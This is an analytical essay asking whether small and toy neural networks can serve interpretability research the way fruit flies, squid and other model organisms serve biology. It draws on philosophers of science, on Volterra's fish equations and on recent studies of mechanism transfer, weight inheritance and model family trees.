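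GPT-2 small has a far wider target because it handles grammar, names, facts and many other aspects of text, and researchers can study how these abilities interact in one network. Its equivalent of a standard strain is a single published set of weights. Its intended scope is language models in general, though GPT-2 small lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Pythia comes closest to a model organism. EleutherAI trained the main models on the same text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each during training, so researchers can follow a model's development as embryologists follow an embryo's. Researchers later trained more versions with different random seeds, and Trott has used Pythia to measure how far findings carry over from one network to another. Pythia includes models of different sizes, seeds and stages of training, which makes it a family of specimens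 of the sort Ankeny and Leonelli describe. But like the original GPT-2, it was not trained to follow instructions, so researchers can't use it to study the effects of that training.

### Tools and stock centres

The field also has parts of a repertoire. In 2022 Conjecture described the lack of good tools as a strong barrier for newcomers. Neel Nanda was then developing EasyTransformer, a library to make the insides of language models accessible. It was later renamed TransformerLens and became a standard tool. Hugging Face works rather like a stock centre, since researchers can download the weights of GPT-2, Pythia and many other models from it. Neuronpedia, a public database of features that researchers have found inside models, resembles FlyBase.

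Much of the newer infrastructure supports language models larger than GPT-2 small. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large collection of tools for finding features in its Gemma 2 models, and in late 2025 it released a version for Gemma 3. An open-source library for tracing circuits, released in May 2025, initially supported a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with about 1 billion. Some recent work still uses older models, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, from 2026, uses the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

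So researchers are building shared resources for small but complete language models rather than for toy networks. This makes sense because a database is worth maintaining only if people keep finding new things to put in it, which they won't for a network that one team can analyse fully in a few months.

### Are toy networks Krogh organisms?

Most toy networks are more like the squid than the fruit fly. Researchers choose or build them because one phenomenon is easy to see in them. They rarely agree on a standard version, and they don't try to learn everything else about language models from the same network. For example, they wouldn't study factual recall in a network that only adds.

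The comparison with the squid is imperfect because the sparsity that the researchers built into the superposition network is part of what causes superposition. The width of the squid's axon was convenient for Hodgkin and Huxley, but it didn't cause the mechanism they discovered. Nobody had to check other nerves for giant axons before projecting their result, but anyone who projects the superposition result to a large model has to check whether that model has sparse features.

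This is partly a dispute about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any organism that serves as a model of another a "minimal" model organism, and reserves "complex" for those that also meet criteria such as standardisation. By that usage a toy network could count as a minimal one. Ankeny and Leonelli would object for a different reason. In 2011 they argued that their type of model is probably distinctive to biology, and they doubted that non-living things could be studied in terms of development, evolutionary history or genes. Networks are at least a partial exception, because training is a kind of development and Pythia's saved copies record it, though networks have no obvious equivalent of evolutionary history.

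Calling toy networks Krogh organisms implies that a successful projection about one phenomenon gives little reason to trust a projection from the same network about another. Squid, for example, have been excellent for studying nerve impulses, but that does not make them a good guide to digestion.

### The same network in every laboratory

Networks are better than any animal in one respect, which is that two laboratories can study exactly the same network, down to every weight. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this point in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists may study the same species, but they study different brains, so a neuron that one of them finds interesting is not available to the others. The animal also changes and eventually dies, whereas hundreds of people can investigate the same artificial neuron for years.

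Stock centres exist to supply biologists with specimens that are as close to identical as possible, but they never fully succeed, as the variants of the Columbia strain show. Copies of a downloaded network don't differ through mutation or growing conditions. If two teams disagree about what a neuron in GPT-2 small does, they can't blame a difference between their specimens, so either one of them has made a mistake or they are asking different questions.

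A drawback of GPT-2 small is that every laboratory studies the same individual, so a second laboratory that repeats an experiment tests only the first laboratory's analysis. A laboratory that repeats an experiment on flies uses different flies, and so also tests whether the result holds for more than a few individuals.

Suppose half of all networks trained by some recipe have a certain circuit. If laboratories all study the same network, and it has the circuit, they will all confirm the finding. They would soon learn that the circuit isn't universal if they also studied networks trained from other seeds. This is why it matters that Sharkey and colleagues ask for several seeds. Perfect standardisation helps researchers check an analysis, but they need varied networks to learn how far a finding extends.

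### What belongs to the fly and what belongs to its community

Ankeny and Leonelli sort the components of a repertoire into characteristics of the organism, of the community and of the wider landscape. Within the first group, they separate an organism's own traits from those researchers attribute to it. The table gives some of their examples and the nearest equivalents for networks.

| What the condition concerns | In biology | For networks |
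|---|---|---|
| The object itself | Small size, short life cycle, small genome | Few parameters, cheap training, accessible activations |
| What researchers attribute to the object | Representational scope and target | The models and phenomena they hope to learn about |
| The community | Stock centres, databases, sharing, steady funding | Published weights, shared tools, feature databases |
| The wider landscape | Institutional support, rules on intellectual property | Willingness of companies to release models, licences |

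Being an organism is not on the list, and it couldn't distinguish model organisms from other organisms, such as pigeons and terrapins. Similarly, a particular network can't be a good guide to others just because it is a neural network.

Scope is also among the things that researchers attribute to an organism. When biologists first projected results from flies and worms to other animals, their working assumption was that evolution had conserved the basic processes, and for the most part they couldn't yet test it. Some of their expectations held up, as when biologists discovered in 1983 that certain fly genes contain a sequence, the homeobox, that is conserved across the animal kingdom. But early researchers also expected simpler organisms to have smaller genomes, and the amount of DNA in a species turned out to be a poor guide to its complexity.

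Stock centres and databases help biologists compare species on a large scale and so find out which projections hold. Much of the current confidence in the fruit fly comes from such comparisons. The community's contribution is still indirect, because these resources can't make a fly's genes any more like a person's.

An argument that rests only on kind-membership leaves all of this out. It puts the toy network in the position of the fly before anyone had compared its genes with those of other animals, when projecting from the fly was reasonable but risky. Shared ancestry gave biologists at least one general reason to expect that findings in flies would also hold in humans.

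## Whether laboratory organisms are samples or representations

Philosophers agree that biologists have learned about other animals by studying the fruit fly, but they disagree about how the inference works. Some think biologists use the fly as a sample, much as an inspector tests a few bottles from a batch. Others think they use it as a representation, more like a map. The difference matters for small networks because the two uses need different evidence. Generalizing from a sample requires a reason to think the larger group is uniform, while a representation has to match its target in the relevant respects.

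Levy and Currie (2015) argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that model organisms are samples, unlike theoretical models, whose makers specify the relevant features and compare them with those of a target. The paper's main examples are the fruit fly and a pair of equations about fish.

### Volterra's fish

During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped. The marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona discovered that predators made up a larger share of the fish after the war than before it. His father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, tried to explain this by imagining a much simpler sea. It contained one predator and one prey species, which met at random, and the prey would have multiplied without limit if nothing had eaten them. With $V$ for the number of prey and $P$ for the number of predators, Volterra's equations are

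$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

The prey multiply at rate $r$ and the predators die at rate $m$. The number $a$ sets how often predators catch prey, and $b$ sets how many new predators each catch supports. These equations are now called the Lotka-Volterra equations, because the chemist Alfred Lotka had published essentially the same model a year earlier, in 1925.

In this imaginary sea, both populations rise and fall in cycles. Over a full cycle each returns to its starting point, so its average growth rate must be zero. The predators' growth rate is $baV - m$, so the prey must average $m/(ba)$. The prey's growth rate is $r - aP$, so the predators must average $r/a$. Fishing that removes both species at a rate $f$ lowers $r$ by $f$ and raises $m$ by $f$, which changes the averages to

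$$\bar{V} = \frac{m+f}{ba}, \qquad \bar{P} = \frac{r-f}{a}$$

Moderate fishing therefore increases the average number of prey and reduces the average number of predators. For example, suppose that $r = 1$, $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$ and $m = 0.5$, and count the fish in thousands:

| | Average prey | Average predators | Predators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing at rate 0.2 | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| No fishing | 10 | 10 | 50% |

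When fishing stops, the predators' share rises, as D'Ancona had observed.

Volterra had chosen every property of the imaginary sea, so he knew which of them produced this result. The crucial property was that predators slow the growth of the prey population, while prey speed up the growth of the predator population. Real fisheries share this feature, and Volterra concluded that the equations explained what had happened in the Adriatic. He also expected them to apply to any system with the same basic structure.

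### Flies from the window sill

Nobody designed the fruit fly to resemble other animals. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students at Columbia University caught their first flies on window sills and in backyards. They bred the flies and found that some genes tend to be inherited together, which let them map the positions of genes on chromosomes. They applied their findings to other organisms, including moths, pigeons, cats, rabbits and several plants.

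Levy and Currie take this from a book that Morgan's group published in 1915. It need not conflict with the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the fly became a model for other species only from the 1950s. Morgan's group could have believed that one basic mechanism was widespread without using the fly as a general stand-in for other animals.

According to Levy and Currie, biologists treat the fly as a specimen of a larger class, even after breeding and altering it for the laboratory. Levy and Currie add that belonging to the class does not by itself justify generalizing to its other members. So they defend the idea that flies are samples but would reject the third step of the argument about networks, which treats a finding about one member of a kind as evidence about the rest. They describe three ways in which biologists draw conclusions about a target by studying an organism.

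### Checking the target

The most direct way to learn whether a finding in one species holds in another is to study the second species. After finding a gene in flies, biologists can search for it in mice and test what it does there. The fly is then only "a guide for what to look for", as Levy and Currie put it, because the evidence about mice comes from studying them directly.

This brings back the extrapolator's circle, since biologists who have already studied the mouse may no longer need the fly.

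The same is true of networks. If researchers examine a large language model and find that it stores features in overlapping directions, their evidence comes from that model. They may have got the idea from the superposition network, which is valuable, but they could also have got it from a calculation or a lucky guess.

One response to the circle is to check only part of the target. Parkkinen and Williamson (2020), in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, describe Daniel Steel's method of comparative process tracing. Researchers look for a bottleneck in the mechanism, a step through which all earlier steps must act. They then need to compare the object and the target only from the bottleneck onwards.

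Partial checks can miss dangerous differences, however. The drug TGN1412 activated certain immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell was identical in humans and the monkeys used to test the drug. Researchers gave six volunteers one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused the monkeys no harm. The drug set off a severe immune reaction that began to damage the volunteers' organs. A likely explanation is that the human cells behind this reaction have the receptor, while the equivalent cells in the monkeys don't.

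The researchers had compared the right receptor, and the drug acted on it in both species, but humans also had another mechanism that responded to the drug. Parkkinen and Williamson call the general problem masking, because an additional mechanism can hide or change the effect of a shared one. A large language model could similarly store features in overlapping directions, as the superposition network does, but have other components that remove most of the resulting interference. A researcher who compared only how the two networks store features would then overestimate how much interference affects the large model's answers.

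### Circumstantial evidence and common ancestry

The second route uses what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence. Biologists who know that many species are alike in some broad way may infer that a more detailed finding from one of them also holds in the others.

Physiologists had found that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in squid, cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and the hearts of mammals. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley therefore suggested that the basic mechanism they had worked out in the squid's giant axon might be the same in many of these tissues, although the exact numbers might differ.

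This reasoning largely avoids the extrapolator's circle because the evidence about the other species was much cruder than the finding from the squid. Physiologists could observe how a frog's nerve responded to more sodium without knowing how the nerve worked. Experiments on the squid revealed the detailed mechanism, and the cruder experiments gave a reason to expect the same mechanism in other species.

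The third route is common ancestry. Biologists expect related species to have kept features inherited from a shared ancestor, and they often combine this inference with circumstantial evidence. Levy and Currie think inference from ancestry is nearly unique to biology, so researchers who study small networks will mostly have to rely on the other two routes or use their networks as theoretical models.

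### The beetles

An organism can also serve as a theoretical model. In 1977 Michael Wade published an experiment on group selection, in which traits spread because groups that have them do better than other groups. Wade kept populations of flour beetles under different conditions, some favouring selection between groups and others selection between individuals.

Wade's beetles stood in for populations that are hard to study in the wild, or that evolve over much longer periods. Wade did not think that the results applied especially to beetles, or even to insects. Whether they apply to a population of birds depends on whether selection acts on the birds in a similar way, and hardly at all on how closely birds are related to beetles. Levy and Currie therefore count this work with live beetles as theoretical modelling.

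They give a more recent example with yeast. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues grew yeast in conditions that favoured larger size, and it evolved into clumps of many cells. The researchers presented this as a new origin of multicellular life. Critics replied that peculiarities of yeast had affected the result, which would make it less significant for the theory of how multicellular life evolves.

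The dispute suggests that we can tell the two uses apart by asking whether a result would still be worth having if it didn't generalize. If a fruit fly mechanism turned out to be peculiar to insects, biologists would stop projecting it to mammals, but they would still have learned something about insects. Researchers did not run the yeast experiment mainly to learn about yeast, so its result loses much of its value if it depends on a peculiarity of yeast.

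### Did the researchers use the superposition network like the beetles?

The superposition network is a real neural network, but Elhage and colleagues used it much as Wade used the beetles. Like Volterra, they began with a puzzling observation. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to one clear thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In large language models such neurons seemed rare, and many neurons responded to several unrelated things (polysemanticity). Superposition was a possible explanation, since a network with more features than neurons can't give every feature its own neuron.

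"Toy Models of Superposition" tests its explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated features by training small networks on data built to contain more sparse features than the network has dimensions. Anyone applying the result to a language model has to check whether that model's features are also sparse and more numerous than its dimensions, just as anyone applying Volterra's equations to real fish has to check whether the fish affect each other as the equations assume.

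The researchers' attitude to peculiarities also fits this reading. Elhage and colleagues thought the pentagons and other shapes were worth studying partly because anything about them that carried over to other networks could be very useful. How one tiny network arranges five invented features is of little interest in itself, so a shape that appears only there matters little, like a peculiarity of yeast that other organisms don't share.

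The beetles are samples of a broad class, evolving populations, because a population of beetles in flour actually evolves. The superposition network is likewise a sample of networks trained by gradient descent. But classes this broad support very few projections. The conclusion about birds still depends on whether their groups compete as Wade's did, and the conclusion about language models still depends on what their features are like.

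Using a real organism or network does have an advantage. Levy and Currie mention that some philosophers think experiments on living things can provide a proof of concept that equations can't. Wade did not have to stipulate how beetles reproduce, nor did Elhage and colleagues have to stipulate which solution gradient descent would find. But a proof of concept doesn't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

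The four-step argument therefore omits that researchers can use a real network either the way they use a fly or the way Wade used his beetles, and that each use requires different evidence.

### Parkkinen: surrogate sources of evidence

Parkkinen (2018), in *Are Model Organisms Theoretical Models?*, agrees with Levy and Currie that model organisms differ from theoretical models but distinguishes them in a different way. On Parkkinen's account, model organisms and other concrete models are surrogate sources of evidence, and researchers extrapolate results from them to a target. A theoretical model provides no new evidence of this kind. It helps people work out what follows from what they already know or assume about the target, reasoning that may be too complicated to do in their heads.

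Volterra's equations fit this description well. The effect of fishing follows from assumptions about how fish eat, breed and die, but few people would see it without the algebra. Wade's beetles are concrete, so Parkkinen's account would seem to class them with the fruit fly rather than the equations.

The superposition network would also be a surrogate source of evidence, whereas the calculation for two features and one hidden number is a theoretical model. Classifying the network this way seems right for gradient descent but less helpful for the features, whose sparsity the researchers assumed. Someone might overlook this assumption by classifying the whole network as surrogate evidence, or overlook what the training revealed by classifying it as a theoretical model.

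### Sartori: organisms as representations

Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that organisms represent their targets just as scientific models do. He relies on the DEKI account of representation, which the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen developed and which Ankeny and Leonelli had already applied to organisms. The name comes from four conditions, which for a fly that represents humans are:

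- Denotation: biologists use the fly to stand for humans.
- Exemplification: the fly has certain properties, and the way biologists study it makes them stand out.
- Key: a rule translates these properties into properties that humans might have, as the key to a map does for distances.
- Imputation: biologists attribute the translated properties to humans, rightly or wrongly.

The key is the most important part of Sartori's case against Levy and Currie. Biologists often don't expect a target to have exactly the property they found in the organism. A simple key might adjust a drug dose for body weight. A more complicated one concerns the proteins that help fold DNA inside a cell. The main protein that marks the boundaries between folded regions in vertebrates appears at only 28% of the boundaries in flies, where other proteins are probably more important. Biologists can still learn about human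 DNA from flies by matching proteins that do the same job, but with respect to the proteins themselves, the fly isn't typical of a class that includes humans.

Sartori also thinks that Levy and Currie exaggerate how well people understand theoretical models. Physicists took about 200 years to realise that Newtonian models can behave randomly. Volterra, too, needed background knowledge about real populations to justify comparing them with his equations. Sartori thinks that organisms and models differ at most in degree.

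The DEKI account is useful for the superposition network because it requires researchers to state the key. Elhage and colleagues used the network to stand for larger ones, and it clearly exemplified overlapping features. The key must specify what to attribute to a large model, since they don't expect one to have five features arranged in a pentagon. One possible key comes from their finding that, when features greatly outnumber hidden numbers, doubling the hidden numbers doubles how many features the network stores. This suggests carrying over the ratio of features to hidden numbers. If a small network stores 60 features in 30 hidden numbers, a layer with 4,096 hidden numbers should store 8,192 features of the same sparsity.

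That answer follows from the key but may still be false. In Sartori's example, a person can read a treasure map perfectly, go to the spot marked X and find an empty cave. In a language model, some features are probably much rarer or more important than others, so the simple ratio may not hold. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize, which in effect meant that they did not yet have a key they trusted.

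The DEKI account doesn't make projection easier. Sartori says that the justification for believing a representation has to come largely from outside it, for example from tests on the target or from background knowledge. He also denies that catching flies in the wild is either necessary or sufficient to justify an inference from those flies. He disagrees with Levy and Currie about whether organisms are representations, but all three agree that being a real organism is not enough to justify an inference.

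### Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda: organisms as carriers

Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Representing with model organisms*, try to settle the dispute by distinguishing a model from its carrier, the object on which researchers build it. They think organisms are carriers, not models, and that a model includes only the part of the organism that researchers select, together with their interpretation of it.

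One of their examples is the ABC model of flower development, which biologists based on thale cress and the snapdragon. It explains a flower's parts by three gene activities:

| Gene activity | Part of the flower |
|---|---|
| A | Sepals |
| A and B | Petals |
| B and C | Stamens |
| C | Carpels |

The model includes these activities and where they occur in the developing flower, but leaves out nearly everything else about the plant, including its roots and leaves. Biologists can use the model to represent flower development in other species, but the whole plant does not represent another whole plant. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda criticise Sartori on this point. They find his description of a population of flies as a "genome-representation" implausible because biologists model a specific process, such as how chromosomes exchange genetic material.

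Researchers can build many models on one organism. *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms* describes three hypothetical models of this kind. The first applies only to mice, rats and their close relatives, the second to mammals and the third to all animals. It would therefore be a mistake to ask how widely findings from the organism as a whole generalize.

The superposition network is also a carrier in this sense. Researchers have used it as the basis for a model of how features share dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues also studied sudden jumps during its training and found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Each finding could hold in a different range of networks, so evidence that one holds in language models would not establish that the others do.

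The idea of a carrier also helps locate errors. If a language model turns out to store its features differently from the superposition network, the error is in the model that researchers built on the network, or in their decision to apply that model to language models, and not in the network's weights.

### A small language model as a sample

Researchers can use a small language model much as biologists use a fruit fly. When Eldan and Li compared wide and deep TinyStories networks, the stories already contained the features of English that might produce a difference, including ones nobody had thought of, much as Morgan's flies came with their own chromosomes. Eldan and Li did not first list those features and build them into the data.

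To project the result to a large model, researchers need a reason to think that language models respond to width and depth in similar ways. They could gather circumstantial evidence by training networks of several intermediate sizes, on different kinds of text, and testing only whether the broad pattern persists. This would take less compute than training large models of different shapes. If the pattern persisted, they would have a better reason to project a detailed explanation from the smallest network, as Hodgkin and Huxley did from the squid.

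Without such evidence, a sample can be badly misleading. In the 1970s Akira Endo and colleagues tested compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering statins, on rats. According to Parkkinen and Williamson, it had almost no effect on the rats' cholesterol, and the company nearly abandoned it. Endo's group later found that a rat's liver compensates by producing more of the enzyme the drug blocks. The drug worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now widely used to prevent heart disease. Rats, dogs and monkeys are all mammals, but nobody had checked beforehand whether rats regulate cholesterol as humans do.

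The table compares the two ways of using a small network.

| | Superposition network | Small language model as a sample |
|---|---|---|
| Why it might resemble a large model | Researchers built in the properties they think matter | Language models may be uniform in the relevant respect |
| What researchers need to check | Whether the large model's features are sparse and outnumber its dimensions | Whether varied language models show the same broad pattern |
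| What happens if the result is peculiar to the network | It loses most of its interest | It still applies to similar small models |

Researchers can use a small language model without treating it as a sample. For example, to find out whether repetition in the training text makes networks memorise, a researcher could train TinyStories networks on the same stories, changing only how often each story appears. The aim would be to learn about repetition rather than children's stories, so the researcher would be using the networks as Wade used the beetles. Applying the result to a large model would require finding out how repetitive that model's training text was.

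## What could take the place of common descent

Biologists can often project a finding from one species to another because the two share an ancestor, which is one of the three routes that Levy and Currie describe. Networks trained from scratch have no ancestors, so researchers who want to project from small networks to large ones in a similar way need something else that makes the networks alike.

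### How ancestry supports an inference

When two species inherit a trait from the same ancestor, the ancestor is a common cause of the trait in both. Levy and Currie point out that scientists can't take common causes for granted, since similar things may arise separately. Evolutionary theory gives biologists a reason to expect common causes, because organisms pass on many of their traits with few errors.

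Biologists call a trait homologous if two lineages inherited it from a common ancestor, like the bones in a bat's wing and a human arm. They call it homoplastic if it evolved separately in each lineage, like the wings of bats and butterflies, and nobody could work out the structure of one of these wings by studying the other.

Homology limits how far two versions of a trait can differ. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, by Parkkinen and Williamson, explains that evolution changes an inherited mechanism piece by piece, and that the organism must be able to survive each change. More basic mechanisms tend to change less. For example, yeast and humans still share much of the chemical pathway that makes cholesterol in people, although it makes a different final substance in yeast. Researchers have therefore used yeast to study how statins affect cells.

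Levy and Currie's main example is the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives deep in the southern oceans. Biologists have no live specimens whose metabolism they could measure. In 2010 Rosa and Seibel estimated it from smaller squid in the same family, using an inference with two steps:

1. The smaller squid have similar metabolisms, so their common ancestor probably did too.
2. The colossal squid descends from the same ancestor, so it has probably kept this kind of metabolism.

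Rosa and Seibel concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators in the region, and that it probably floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it. For this estimate, they needed a general model of metabolism as well as common ancestry, because they were extrapolating from small squid to one weighing half a ton. AI researchers similarly need to know how a finding changes with the size of a network.

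Ancestry can also fail to show which species is the better model for humans. According to Trott's discussion of Steel, aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice, which detoxify the poison very effectively. Because rats and mice are equally closely related to humans, toxicologists had to compare how the three species process aflatoxins to learn that the rat was the better model.

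Levy and Currie consider inference from ancestry nearly unique to biology, but they mention languages and other cultural products as possible exceptions, because researchers have drawn family trees for these too. Language models might be another exception. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) call them "a new kind of cultural artefact" and use methods from genetics to draw their family tree.

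### Four possible substitutes

Toy networks have only some of the features that might take the place of common descent. The table shows what each toy network shares with a large language model.

| | Superposition network | Modular-addition network | TinyStories network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training rule | Gradient descent only | Gradient descent and a one-layer transformer | Both, at a smaller size |
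| Training data | None | None | Some simple English |
| Descent of weights | None | None | None |
| Task | Fitting many features into few dimensions, if the large model has to do this too | None in ordinary training | Predicting the next word |

### Architecture and training rule

Some properties follow from how researchers build and train a network. Transformers have skip connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output:

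$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

The block $F_\ell$ therefore only has to learn a correction to what it receives. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiplied the table of weights leading into each block by the table leading out of it. They measured how much of the resulting table $M$ lies along its diagonal:

$$s(M) = \frac{|\mathrm{tr}(M)|}{\lVert M \rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the diagonal numbers, and the denominator measures the overall size of the table. After training, this score was high only for tables from the same block, so Thakur and Khoury could match the tables by their weights alone. They matched all the neuron layers correctly in six families of language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, compared with at most 4% before training. Small image classifiers with 24 layers showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when they removed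 the skip connections.

Someone who found this pattern in a small network with skip connections could have successfully projected it to Llama 2. The superposition network has no skip connections, so no one could have found the pattern there. The pattern also gives no information about what a block computes.

Shared design is a weaker reason to expect the same working parts. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali and colleagues trained networks of 26 designs, with 7 million to 124 million parameters, using several random seeds for each design. They compared attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each draw on earlier tokens in their own way. For each head in one network, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another. In one eight-layer design, average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.7 in the fifth. Deeper networks diverged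 more in their middle layers, which is discouraging for projecting results from small models to large ones.

The residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, was more stable across seeds than the attention heads were. A researcher can therefore expect two networks trained with the same recipe to have similar residual streams, but has less reason to assume that the same heads contribute to them. Weight decay made the heads of deeper networks more alike, with almost no effect on performance.

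Networks that behave the same can also differ in how many units carry the answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all of them got every answer right. They then replaced the activations of chosen units with activations from a different input to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer in each network. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

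### When a mechanism appears, and where

Before asking whether two networks share a mechanism, researchers have to decide what would count as the same one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms may correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job |
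| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It has a similar geometry in the weights or activations |

Trott thinks that only the first is strictly necessary, but that the others can make researchers more confident that two mechanisms are the same. *What, Where, and How*, a 2026 study of models that process computer code, also divides the question. It reports that the same languages share more of their internal structure across different models, but that the amount they share varies.

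Trott tested the developmental and positional correspondences on attention heads that attend to the previous token. These are a promising case because the previous word is obviously useful for predicting the next one. Trott used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which makes 36 networks, and examined each at 16 points in training. The networks read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

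$$\text{score} = \frac{a_2 + a_3 + \dots + a_n}{n-1}$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that the head directs from token $i$ to the one before it. If a head directs 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention to the previous token at the last three positions of a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8.

In networks of all four sizes, a head with a high score tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens in the training run. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores. In larger networks, these scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and peaked higher.

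The position of these heads was much less regular than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter networks, the strongest heads were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Across network sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. Trott concludes that the heads appear at systematic times but not in systematic positions.

The curves of two networks had an average correlation of 0.99 if the networks were the same size and 0.95 if they were not. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Networks of different sizes resembled each other more when both were larger, which is a more interesting result. It is encouraging for projection, but it concerns timing, and Bali and colleagues found that heads diverge more in deeper networks.

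All 36 networks in Trott's experiment share a basic design and training text, so the experiment can't show whether the regular timing depends on either. Trott tested no network larger than 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Trott also measured only where the heads direct their attention, and didn't remove any to see whether the network's predictions got worse.

### Training data

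If mechanisms develop because they exploit patterns in the data, two networks trained on data with the same patterns might develop the same mechanisms. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) traces mechanisms in toy and large models to hierarchical structure in their data. It cites earlier work in which models generalized better in natural language if they were first trained on an artificial hierarchical language. If shared structure is enough, toy networks trained on invented data could help researchers study large models, as long as the data had the right structure. Researchers would still have to establish that a large model's training text has that structure.

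A phenomenon called subliminal learning offers a way to compare the effects of data and starting weights. Researchers give a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and have it generate lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers can acquire the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this requires both models to start from the same random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that claim with Pythia and OLMo, another open family of language models. They counted a student as a success if it gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did.

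| What teacher and student share | Successful students | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not the text | 37% | 2.1 |
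| OLMo: text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Preferences could pass between models that shared neither starting weights nor text, and even between Pythia and OLMo, so none of these things has to be shared. In OLMo, sharing the text helped somewhat more than sharing the starting weights, but using the same model helped far more than either.

Subliminal learning is only a rough measure of whether two models work alike. Tang and colleagues also trained Pythia students on random numbers that matched the frequencies of the teacher's numbers, and this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. Two models could respond similarly to such frequencies but otherwise have different mechanisms.

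### Descent of weights

Some networks do have ancestors. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, and pruning removes some of its weights. In both cases the new model inherits weights from the old one.

Thakur and Khoury detected this inheritance by subtracting the diagonal pattern, which all trained networks with skip connections have, and comparing what remained. Related networks scored near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. In tests on small language models trained on TinyStories, the score separated every descendant from every independently trained network. It also identified the three relatives of Llama 2 among ten public models with the same architecture. So for networks of the same shape, researchers can distinguish homology from homoplasy by comparing their weights.

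Descent gives a strong reason to expect a mechanism to carry over, unless later training has changed it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models. A researcher who understood a mechanism in Llama 2 could reasonably expect to find it in many models derived from Llama 2.

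But this doesn't help anyone project from toy networks, because developers don't make large language models by fine-tuning toy ones. Fine-tuning also leaves a model's size unchanged, so it mostly connects large models with other large models.

Distillation can connect networks of different sizes. A small student network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. If the student starts from fresh weights, it inherits none of the teacher's weights, so Thakur and Khoury's score classes the two as unrelated. The mechanisms of student and teacher may still partly correspond. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers, and finds some of the teacher's late-layer mechanisms in compressed form in the student's upper layers.

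*Circuit Distillation* (2025) goes further by training students to match a teacher's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs. These students performed better than ones trained to match outputs alone. A small network made this way could be a much better guide to its teacher than an ordinary toy network. But researchers have to identify the teacher's mechanisms before they can train the student to match them, so they face the extrapolator's circle again.

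### Family trees of language models

Developers don't always disclose which model they started from, so several groups have tried to reconstruct the family tree. Yax and colleagues treat a prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as its variants, or alleles. They give each model 128 prompts, collect 32 answers to each, and compare the answers with a formula from population genetics:

$$S(P_1, P_2) = \frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_1(a|g)^2 \,\sum_{g}\sum_{a} P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

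Here $P_1(a|g)$ is how often the first model continues prompt $g$ with $a$. The distance between two models is $-\log S$, which is zero if their answers have the same distribution. Suppose there is only one prompt, and the first model completes it with "mat" 80% of the time and "sofa" 20% of the time. A second model that splits 60% and 40% is at a distance of 0.06 from the first. A third that splits 10% and 90% is at a distance of 1.06, so the tree would place it much further away.

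Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and it mostly grouped them into their known families. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented structure exactly. Distances between models also predicted benchmark scores fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.68.
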